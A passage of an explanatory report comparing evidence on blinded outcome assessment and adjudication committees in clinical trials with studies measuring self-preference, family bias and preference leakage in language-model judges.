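| Comparison | 686 | 563 | 18% |

The unequal shortfall is differential error. Because the two sets of assessors judged almost the same patients, the group sizes nearly cancel, and the totals give a ratio of relative risks of (421/563) / (649/686) = 0.79. Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled the results of the individual trials and obtained 0.78.

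Very few assessments caused the distortion. In the median trial, reclassifying 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. In a multiple sclerosis trial with 140 patients, reclassifying two would have removed it. The 3% figure is consistent with the stroke-trial simulations described earlier.

The blinded and unblinded assessments often differed in more than blinding. The unblinded assessor might be a doctor examining a wound, and the blinded assessor a nurse looking at a photograph. Such differences could distort the comparison even if nobody was biased. If photographs caused more random mistakes, the blinded odds ratio would move towards 1, and the unblinded result would look exaggerated beside it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for five such problems and found at least one in every trial. The problems did not clearly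 affect the results, but the subgroups were too small to be conclusive.

### A committee as the second assessor

The apparent counter-evidence comes from *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. It covers 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which both an endpoint committee and someone at the site assessed the same subjective event. The reviewers divided the odds ratio from the site's verdicts by the one from the committee's, so a value below 1 again means that the site's verdicts were more favourable to the experimental treatment. The pooled ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

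The reviewers then split the trials by whether the site assessors were blinded and by how the committee received its cases.

| Site assessors | Events the committee reviewed | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any method of selection | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded | Identified independently of the site assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Unblinded | Identified by the site assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

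The value of 0.76 is what one would expect if unblinded investigators favoured the new treatment and a committee with its own source of cases corrected them. But it is based on two trials, and its interval includes 1. The value of 1.11 means that the committee's verdicts favoured the new treatment slightly more than the site's did, which could also be due to chance. Cochrane reports a statistically significant difference between the three subgroups (P = 0.03), while Godolphin and colleagues, citing the same review, give a P value of 0.07 for the link with blinding. With either figure, the subgroup results justify further investigation but don't prove that committees correct bias in open trials.

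Farrant and colleagues calculated the result of one trial twice, once from the site investigators' verdicts and once from the adjudication committee's. The trial, POINT, was a double-blind test of clopidogrel after minor strokes. The investigators reported a stroke, heart attack or related death in 299 of the 4,881 patients, and the committee confirmed such an event in 281. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the trial's two groups, was 0.76 by the investigators' verdicts and 0.75 by the committee's, with almost identical confidence intervals.

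The committee changed the result so little because it reduced the event counts in both groups by similar amounts. The number of patients with an event fell from 129 to 121 in the clopidogrel group and from 170 to 160 in the placebo group. The committee had a larger effect on major bleeding, which was much rarer. Investigators and committee agreed on 77.5% of these bleeds, compared with 90.7% of the main events. The hazard ratio for bleeding was 2.58 by one set of verdicts and 2.32 by the other, a clear increase in both cases.

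Stroke trials as a group show the same pattern. Godolphin and colleagues pooled 14 trials whose main endpoint was stroke or a combination that included it. Switching from the investigators' verdicts to the committee's changed the treatment effect by a factor of 1.02, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.10. They found no sign that the committee mattered more in open trials, but only six of the trials were open.

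In two trials of procedures to clear blocked brain arteries, central adjudicators regraded patients' disability from recordings. Regrading weakened the procedure's apparent effect in one trial, moving the odds ratio from 0.50 to 0.57, and slightly strengthened it in the other, from 0.63 to 0.60. If unblinded site staff had consistently favoured the procedure, regrading should have weakened its apparent effect in both trials.

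### Blinded trials compared with unblinded trials

Few trials grade their patients twice, so researchers also compare different trials of similar treatments. In the MetaBLIND study, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did this using 142 meta-analyses, each combining several trials of the same question. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the trials that used blinding with those that did not or whose blinding was unclear.

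The analysis of blinded assessors for subjective outcomes drew on 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, about half of which had blinded their assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. The ratio did not fall as outcomes became more subjective, although observer bias would be expected to make it fall. It was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement, 1.05 for those that needed a moderate amount and 1.10 for those that needed the most, such as scores on a depression scale. All three intervals were wide and included 1.

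Moustgaard and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them. They gave three possible explanations: blinding matters less than most researchers believe, comparisons between trials are unreliable, or the estimates are too imprecise. They recommended repeating the study and continuing to use blinding in trials in the meantime.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later combined 47 studies of blinding, including comparisons within and between trials. These are its results for yes-or-no outcomes when assessors were not blinded.

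| Comparison | Evidence | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials | 3 studies, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between trials | 12 studies, 1,579 trials in meta-analyses | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 1 study, 397 trials | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The first two rows suggest an average exaggeration of 14% to 18%, well below the 36% that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found. The last row adds no new evidence, although it looks like a contradiction. It rests on a single study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND. Pitre and colleagues rated nearly all the studies they reviewed at high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because few had adjusted for other differences between blinded and unblinded trials.

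These figures all concern the benefits of treatments, but lack of blinding may also make treatments look safer than they are. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials that did not blind their participants (a ratio of 0.68, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.88). MetaBLIND compared trials that were not double-blind with trials that were and found a similar ratio for harms of 0.64, although its interval of 0.38 to 1.04 just includes 1. Trials without blinding seem to understate harms on average, even though an unblinded doctor who distrusts a new drug may look harder for side effects.

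### Why the findings can all hold

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, Isabelle Boutron and Philippe Ravaud worked on the study of 21 trials, the Cochrane review and MetaBLIND, so the conflicting results did not come from rival teams. The three studies measured different things, and their results are more compatible than they appear from the headline figures.

One difference is whether the comparison is within trials or between them. When two assessors judge the same patients, the patients and their treatment cannot explain a gap between the verdicts, whereas almost any difference between separate trials could explain a gap in their results. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of having properly hidden the next patient's group from enrolling staff. Adjusting for this barely changed the result, but the team could adjust for only one such feature at a time.

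Some differences between trials could hide a real bias. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials run under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients and less control over whether they take the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding. Such trials may also find smaller benefits. Suppose unblinded assessment multiplies the odds ratio by 0.8, while everyday conditions multiply it by 1.25. The product is 1, so a comparison between trials would show no effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues thought confounding by other flaws in a trial's methods was more likely to exaggerate the effect of blinding than to cancel it, but they could not rule out cancellation.

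The estimates are also imprecise enough that their intervals overlap. An average ratio of about 0.9 lies within the intervals from Hróbjartsson and colleagues (0.43 to 0.96), from MetaBLIND (0.86 to 1.18) and from the within-trial comparisons that Pitre and colleagues pooled (0.81 to 0.92). If the true average is near 0.9, the bias is modest overall but could still be large in some trials and absent in others.

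The effect of blinding probably depends on the kind of outcome, though the evidence for this is weaker than the theory. An assessor has more room for bias in judging whether a wound looks healed than in judging whether a patient is alive. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied. In POINT and two other large stroke trials, committees and investigators agreed on about 90% of events. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the difference could have been due to chance, and MetaBLIND found no such gradient.

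A simpler explanation for the Cochrane result is that the site assessors were already blind in 35 of its 47 trials. They could make mistakes, but they could not systematically favour a treatment they could not identify. Replacing their verdicts with those of another blinded group should therefore leave the average comparison roughly unchanged, as it did in POINT.

In open trials, a blinded committee can leave a biased result unchanged. In the wound trial, for example, the surgeon might report only the wounds he considers unhealed, 14 in one group and 25 in the other. The committee examines photographs of those 39 wounds and confirms every one. Its odds ratio is 0.49, the same as the surgeon's, so the ratio between the two is 1.00. The committee never saw the six wounds that the surgeon wrongly classed as healed. Only the nurse, who examined all 200 patients, could have shown that the odds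 ratio should be 0.75.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a blinded endpoint committee reviewed the verdicts of unblinded clinicians, because such committees often know what the clinician decided or review only the events the clinician reported. A ratio of 1.00 between site and committee therefore shows that the committee changed nothing, not that the site was unbiased.

An AI evaluation would have the same gap if an independent grader rechecked only the outputs that a related judge had failed. The grader could overturn unfair failures but would never see the bad outputs that the judge had passed. If the judge is lenient towards its own model family, those are the errors that matter most.

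### The case against routine adjudication

Critics of endpoint committees argue that adjudication costs trials a lot and changes very little. Godolphin and colleagues cite estimates for nine stroke trials, where adjudication cost about £2,300 for each decision it changed. Its total cost exceeded £100,000 in two of the trials. These figures are approximate because they come from questionnaires that the trial teams answered afterwards.

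Adjudication can also reduce the number of events a trial counts, which lowers its power to detect a difference between treatments. In POINT, the committee reduced the number of patients with a main event by 18. Farrant and colleagues note that site investigators may know of symptoms that never reach the adjudicators, so a rejected event may be real but poorly documented.

A committee that searches for events can instead raise the event count, as in PURSUIT, where it found many more heart attacks than the sites had reported. The change in the count therefore depends heavily on how staff select cases. Finding or losing events equally in both groups affects the precision of a trial's result more than its direction.

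Defenders of committees reply that the safeguard can be valuable even though it did not change the results of past trials. Investigators may diagnose more carefully when they know that experts will check their work, which Godolphin and colleagues call a "policing effect". If so, comparing the sites' diagnoses with the committee's understates the committee's value, because the sites' diagnoses would have been worse without it. None of these studies measured the size of this effect. Measuring it would require assigning some sites to work without a committee and comparing the quality of their diagnoses with that of sites that have one.

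Another argument for adjudication is that it makes a trial's result more credible. The review of stroke trials mentions earlier findings that adjudication reassures trial staff, and Farrant and colleagues add that it may reassure regulators and other users of the data. This is a real benefit if readers would otherwise dismiss the result. But a committee that sees only the cases an unblinded investigator chose to report could make a biased result more believable without making it more accurate.

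The argument from protection is strongest for open trials. A little bias is enough to change a result, nobody can predict which trials will be biased, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues observed enough bias to matter. Random error is usually less of a threat, although Godolphin and colleagues found that it could hide a real treatment effect in small trials and trials with few events.

They therefore consider adjudication in stroke trials more important when the site assessors are not blind than when they are, particularly for the main endpoint. They acknowledge that half of the twelve studies in their review were their own. The trials they could analyse were mostly high-quality ones with fairly objective outcomes, and another 74 that might have qualified for their pooled analysis did not supply enough data.

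Instead of adding a committee, the sponsor can protect an open trial by having a blinded person, like the nurse in the wound trial, make the first assessment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues argue that this is possible in nearly all trials, sometimes with a little ingenuity, and that it is a minor task compared with setting up the trial. A blinded first assessment also avoids selective reporting, provided the assessor sees every patient.

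## Measuring whether a judge favours its own model or family

A language model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and its rival answers 50%, a fair judge will usually prefer the stronger model's answers, even if the judge is that model. Similarly, a surgeon may report good results from his own operations because he is biased or because the operations worked.

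The win rate a judge gives itself therefore reflects both quality and bias. Separating the two requires an outside standard of quality, like the one the blinded nurse provided for the surgeon's verdicts on wounds. Researchers have used answer keys, other models, human raters and other judges of the same answers as the standard. The choice of standard affects which judges look biased and sometimes reverses the finding.

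### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks because a program can check the answers. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven comparison models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If it picked a different winner each time, the team counted a tie.

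The team then looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right and calculated two shares:

legitimate share = (own answer preferred and right) / (own answer preferred)

harmful propensity = (own answer preferred but wrong) / (own answer wrong).

A judge can have both a high legitimate share and a high harmful propensity if its answers are usually right but it also prefers most of its wrong ones. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. For example, a judge might be compared with another model on 1,000 problems where only one of the two answers is right, and the right answer might be the judge's on 970 of them. If the judge prefers its own answer on 920 of those 970 problems and on 26 of the other 30, its legitimate share is 920/946, or 97%, and its harmful propensity is 26/30, or 87%.

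Stronger models were generally better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the tasks and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for knowledge questions and 0.90 for programming. But on maths and knowledge questions, stronger models also tended to have a higher harmful propensity, meaning that they defended a larger share of their mistakes, although they made fewer.

The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages seven rivals with equal weight. The propensity was exactly 100% against five of them, which suggests very few cases, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small.

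Having the judge reason before giving its verdict lowered the propensity. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, the propensity fell from 71% to 56% when the judge wrote out its reasoning. It was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length.

An answer key can show that a judge chose wrongly, but not why. A judge that got the problem wrong itself may be unable to recognise the right answer, no matter which model wrote the wrong one.

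### Gold judgments from other models

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference on tasks without an answer key. It takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate those answers get in a "gold judgment", which combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Their comparison of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions shows why the choice of reference matters. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgment gave them 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so with Llama as the only reference, Qwen would seem to overrate itself.

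The mathematics behind the measure also reveals a weakness. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ), so the score is the average of

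σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ).

Suppose *b* is 0.4. If the two answers are equally good, the bias raises the judge's preference for its own answer from 50% to 60%. If its own answer is much better, with δ at 2, the same bias raises it only from 88% to 92%. Judges with equal bias can therefore get different scores if their opponents differ in strength.

Poor judgement can also look like bias. A judge that guessed would choose its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without favouring itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. From results like these, Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues, however, had found that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more.

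The gold judgment is only an approximation. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, it gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human raters. But it matched the human judgment on only 74% of individual pairs. Both models were Llamas, so the check did not test the gold judgment on comparisons between families.

### Regression against human ratings

Human ratings avoid the need to trust one set of models to assess another, but a judge may be more generous than people are towards every model. Subtracting the human score from the judge's score would then count general generosity as self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, it is

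*J* = *c* + *k* × *H* + *s* × own + *t* × family + error.

*J* is the judge's score for an answer and *H* is the human score. *c* describes how generous the judge's scores are, and *k* describes how closely they follow the human ratings. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *s* measures self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise, so *t* measures family bias.

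Suppose *c* is 0, *k* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25. If humans score an answer 0.5, the judge scores it 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The 0.25 difference stays the same whether the judge's answers are generally better or worse than those of other models.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models also served as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other members of their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

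These biases were small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between the models. Average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the self-preference.

The method's main weakness is noise in the human ratings. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because high scores were common. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. If the human score captures only part of an answer's quality and the judge's own answers are unusually good, the regression can misread the rest of that quality as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings could inflate their estimates.

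Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-3.5 Turbo overrated itself even though it was not one of the strongest models. The pattern also persisted when the team removed the two weakest models' answers, and when it replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a model family excluded from the comparison.

### Several judges on the same answers

Other judges can provide a standard where there are neither answer keys nor human ratings. *Who Judges Matters* does this for whole families, but the idea is easiest to see with single answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each model ranks the same set of answers, including its own. For each answer, the main measure is

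*D* = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive *D* means that the model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. If the other judges rank the answer 3.2 on average and the model ranks it second, *D* is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. The quality of the answer cancels out because every judge ranks the same text.

*Who Judges Matters* tests four open-weight families, meaning that anyone can download the models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded an answer it had written itself, so the study measures family bias and not self-preference. Every judge compared every pair of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders:

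194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments.

The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the scores from the two orders. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average score that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c*. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, and each candidate takes part in half of a judge's comparisons, so the judge's four averages always add up to 2.

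An obvious test for bias compares the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other three families an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, a large apparent bias of +0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so it looks fair, with a difference of only −0.004.

Comparing different judges' scores for the same candidate gives a different result. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, and the Qwen judge scored them 0.076 higher. The other judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, and the Yi judge also scored them 0.076 higher. The obvious test had counted the quality of Qwen's answers as bias, while Yi's weaker answers had hidden the Yi judge's bias.

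| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (95% interval) | Difference within its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) | −0.004 |

A little algebra shows where the obvious test goes wrong. Write each average as

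*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *q*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*),

where *q*(*c*) is the candidate's general strength across all judges and *g*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support it gets from judge *j*. For a family *f*, the two tests then measure

within one judge: 4/3 × [*q*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)]

between judges: 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*).

Only the comparison between judges removes the effect of the candidate's strength. In the obvious test, that effect raises Qwen's result by 0.084 and lowers Yi's by 0.080. Across the four families, the obvious test's results correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' strength, so the test mostly measured how good the candidates were.

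The overall lift was 0.067, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.084. This is larger than a judge's bias toward its own family, because the other judges are not neutral either. When the Yi judge favours Yi over Qwen, it lowers the support for Qwen with which the Qwen judge is compared. If all four judges are equally biased, a lift of 6.7 percentage points means each gives its own family about 5 points more than a neutral judge would.

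The researchers then checked whether people also preferred the answers that related judges favoured. Three annotators labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under criteria fixed in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (kappa 0.48), of which the analysis used 248. An answer from the judge's own family had 1.45 times the odds of winning the judge's support, and 1.47 times after the researchers controlled for the human verdict. Differences in quality that the two annotators saw therefore did not explain the family bias, but their agreement was modest and they may have missed other differences.

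As described earlier, much of the family effect disappears after controlling for how predictable the judge finds each text, with the odds ratio for belonging to the judge's family falling from 1.35 to 1.12. Predictability still may not cause the bias, because similar training could make two models write alike and also value the same things in an answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

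The order of the answers caused more trouble. In 55% of cases, the judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the two answers. Random mistakes alone cannot produce so many reversals, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself 79% of the time, so it must often have chosen by position.

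If a judge's verdict on a pair reversed when the order was swapped, the pair counted as a tie. This cancels the effect of order but also removes any family bias in that pair. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 0.211. Judges whose verdicts reversed less often, such as Qwen, contributed more of those pairs, so this figure is not a better estimate of the bias.

The lift was positive in all 72 ways of running the analysis, but it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the lift from 0.067 to 0.037. All four model families date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended questions in English, so the result may not hold for newer commercial models or for tasks such as maths and programming.

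*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design with image captions and also found bias in every judge. Twelve models described 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. The team put each judge's scores on a common scale and then did the same for each caption writer. All 12 models rated their own captions above the average that the judges gave those captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that described a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

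Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training pipeline. The scores in this study measure how unusual a judge is, not how many marks it adds. The highest was 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges, but a small gap in marks could produce such a score if the other judges agreed closely.

Comparing judges can only reveal bias that differs between them. If all of them overrate long answers, none will stand out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *UDA* that their method, which pulls judges' ratings towards a consensus, could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

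### What remains after allowing for hard questions

A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions that it got wrong, which are likely to be questions it finds hard. On those questions it may choose badly whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

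excess = P(judge prefers its own worse answer) − P(judge prefers another model's worse answer),

where both answers compete against the same better answer. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal.

The team repeated four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen teams, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, how the judges treated other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With that share removed, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

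The correction also explains much of the disagreement about larger models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, always against answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The third column follows from the other two.

| Judge | Preferred its own worse answer | Preferred another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
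| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, so its high score under the gold judgment probably reflected incompetence. The larger judges made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but a larger share of their mistakes were in their own favour.

On other tasks, the remaining self-preference varied widely:

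| Task | Judge | Preferred its own worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 12.3 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

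Individual judges can therefore keep more or less of their apparent bias than the average of about 10%. Where the excess is negative, the reduction is more than 100%, which raises the average reduction. In maths, the average reduction was 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers.

The replacement answers may also differ in quality from the judge's own, since the method ensures only that both are worse than the reference answer. For GPT-4's news summaries, the replacements came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and a Hermes model. If those summaries were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would also produce a negative excess. If the replacements were worse than a strong judge's own answers, the method could exaggerate that judge's bias.

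Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only the two models closest to each judge in overall accuracy as replacements. Across the maths, knowledge and programming tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9, which could be due to chance. The team considered its results consistent across ways of choosing replacements, but for these two judges the closer match lowered the measured self-preference.

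The correction also casts doubt on the benefit of reasoning before a verdict, which can reduce a judge's mistakes without reliably reducing the bias in those that remain. On maths, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 points without written reasoning to 18.4 points with it, while on knowledge questions Qwen2.5-7B's excess fell from 10.3 to −4.8.

Differences in skill could also explain part of the family bias in *Who Judges Matters*. A judge that guessed would give every candidate about 0.5, so guessing could explain why the Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 while the other judges gave it 0.421. Guessing cannot explain the Gemma result, because the Gemma judge scored its own family above 0.5 and the other judges scored it below 0.5.

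Even if confusion explains most self-preference, a model that grades itself can still distort a comparison. Suppose a judge misses 40% of errors on questions it cannot answer and 10% on questions it can, whoever wrote the answer. All of its own errors are on questions it cannot answer, so it misses 40% of them. If half of a rival's errors are on those questions, it misses 25% of the rival's errors. When both models fail 20% of tasks and the judge never marks a correct answer wrong, it reports failure rates of 12% for itself and 15% for the rival.

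This is differential error without favouritism. The correction by Roytburg and colleagues is the right one for testing whether a judge treats its own work specially. A developer choosing a judge needs to know about differential error whether or not it comes from favouritism.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Some judges underrate their own answers. In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings warranted. The effect was strongest for faithfulness, which means keeping to the source without adding unrelated information. Human raters saw little difference between the nine models in faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave low marks, especially to their own answers. Because the effect varies by quality, a single bias score for a judge may not show which qualities are most affected.

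Zhang and colleagues compared the Elo rating each judge gave itself with the average Elo rating it received from the other judges. Elo ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, one small model, glm-4-flash, rated itself 90% above the others' average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below it. On the team's own questions, the range was narrower, from 21% below to 56% above.

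GPT-4o overrated itself relative to human ratings in *Play Favorites*, showed only a weak preference for its own image captions, and underrated itself on Arena-Hard. Both the tasks and the standards of comparison differed, so the studies don't show which difference caused the varying results. A bias measured in one evaluation may not carry over to another, even with the same judge.

Self-preference can also disappear when the answers have no writing style to recognise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints that the models had selected from a shared pool, instead of text they had written. When the judges did not know which model had made each selection, they showed no preference for their own. After controlling for selection quality and judge strictness, the team found a small bias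 against the judges' own selections.

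## Excluding graders with a stake: shared lineage, training role and developer control

Clinical trials keep the doctors who treated the patients, and the sponsor's own staff, from classifying the outcomes. The simplest equivalent for AI is a rule that no model may grade its own outputs. That rule still lets a judge grade a model that was trained on the judge's outputs or selected partly on the judge's scores. It also leaves the developer free to choose the judge and decide which results to publish.

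### Judges and the models they taught

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards a candidate model that was trained on output from the judge or a related model. To measure it, Li and colleagues trained the candidates themselves, so they knew which model had written each candidate's training data.

Three large "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies of a smaller "student" model, each on one teacher's answers. They did this with two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because developers often use other models' text for that training. Finally, the teachers judged the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

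Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of teacher *i*, and let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the average of *W*(*i*, *i*) and *W*(*i*, *j*). The preference leakage score for two teachers is

½ × { [*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*, *j*)] / *A*(*i*, *j*) + [*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*, *i*)] / *A*(*j*, *i*) }.

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. Gemini also gives its own student 60%, again a fifth above the average, so the score is 20%.

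| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but the scores are also consistent with a narrower bias. Since one student's win is the other's loss, both halves of the score come from the same disagreement between two judges, so a high score could mean that both judges are biased or that only one is. If only Gemini favoured its student, the score would be high in both pairs that include Gemini and near zero in the third, as in the table. The third score might instead be near zero because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, which would give neither one's student an advantage. With only three teachers, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

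The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation | Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | A model trained on the judge's answers | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | A close sibling of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
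| Same family, different series | A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter most for an exclusion rule. The judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model to a new student with little loss. A developer that buys training data from another company could therefore end up with a candidate tied to GPT-4o without using GPT-4o itself.

The low leakage score for distant relatives is harder to interpret because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker models. When a judge guesses, the score moves towards zero regardless of the judge's ties.

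The score also depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. It was 23.6% when the student imitated the teacher's answers, and 5.2% when the teacher only picked the better of two existing answers and the student learned from those choices. When the student saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, the score was −2.7%. The team also mixed the teacher's answers with other data, so that they made up between 10% and 70% of the total. Leakage rose with that share, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

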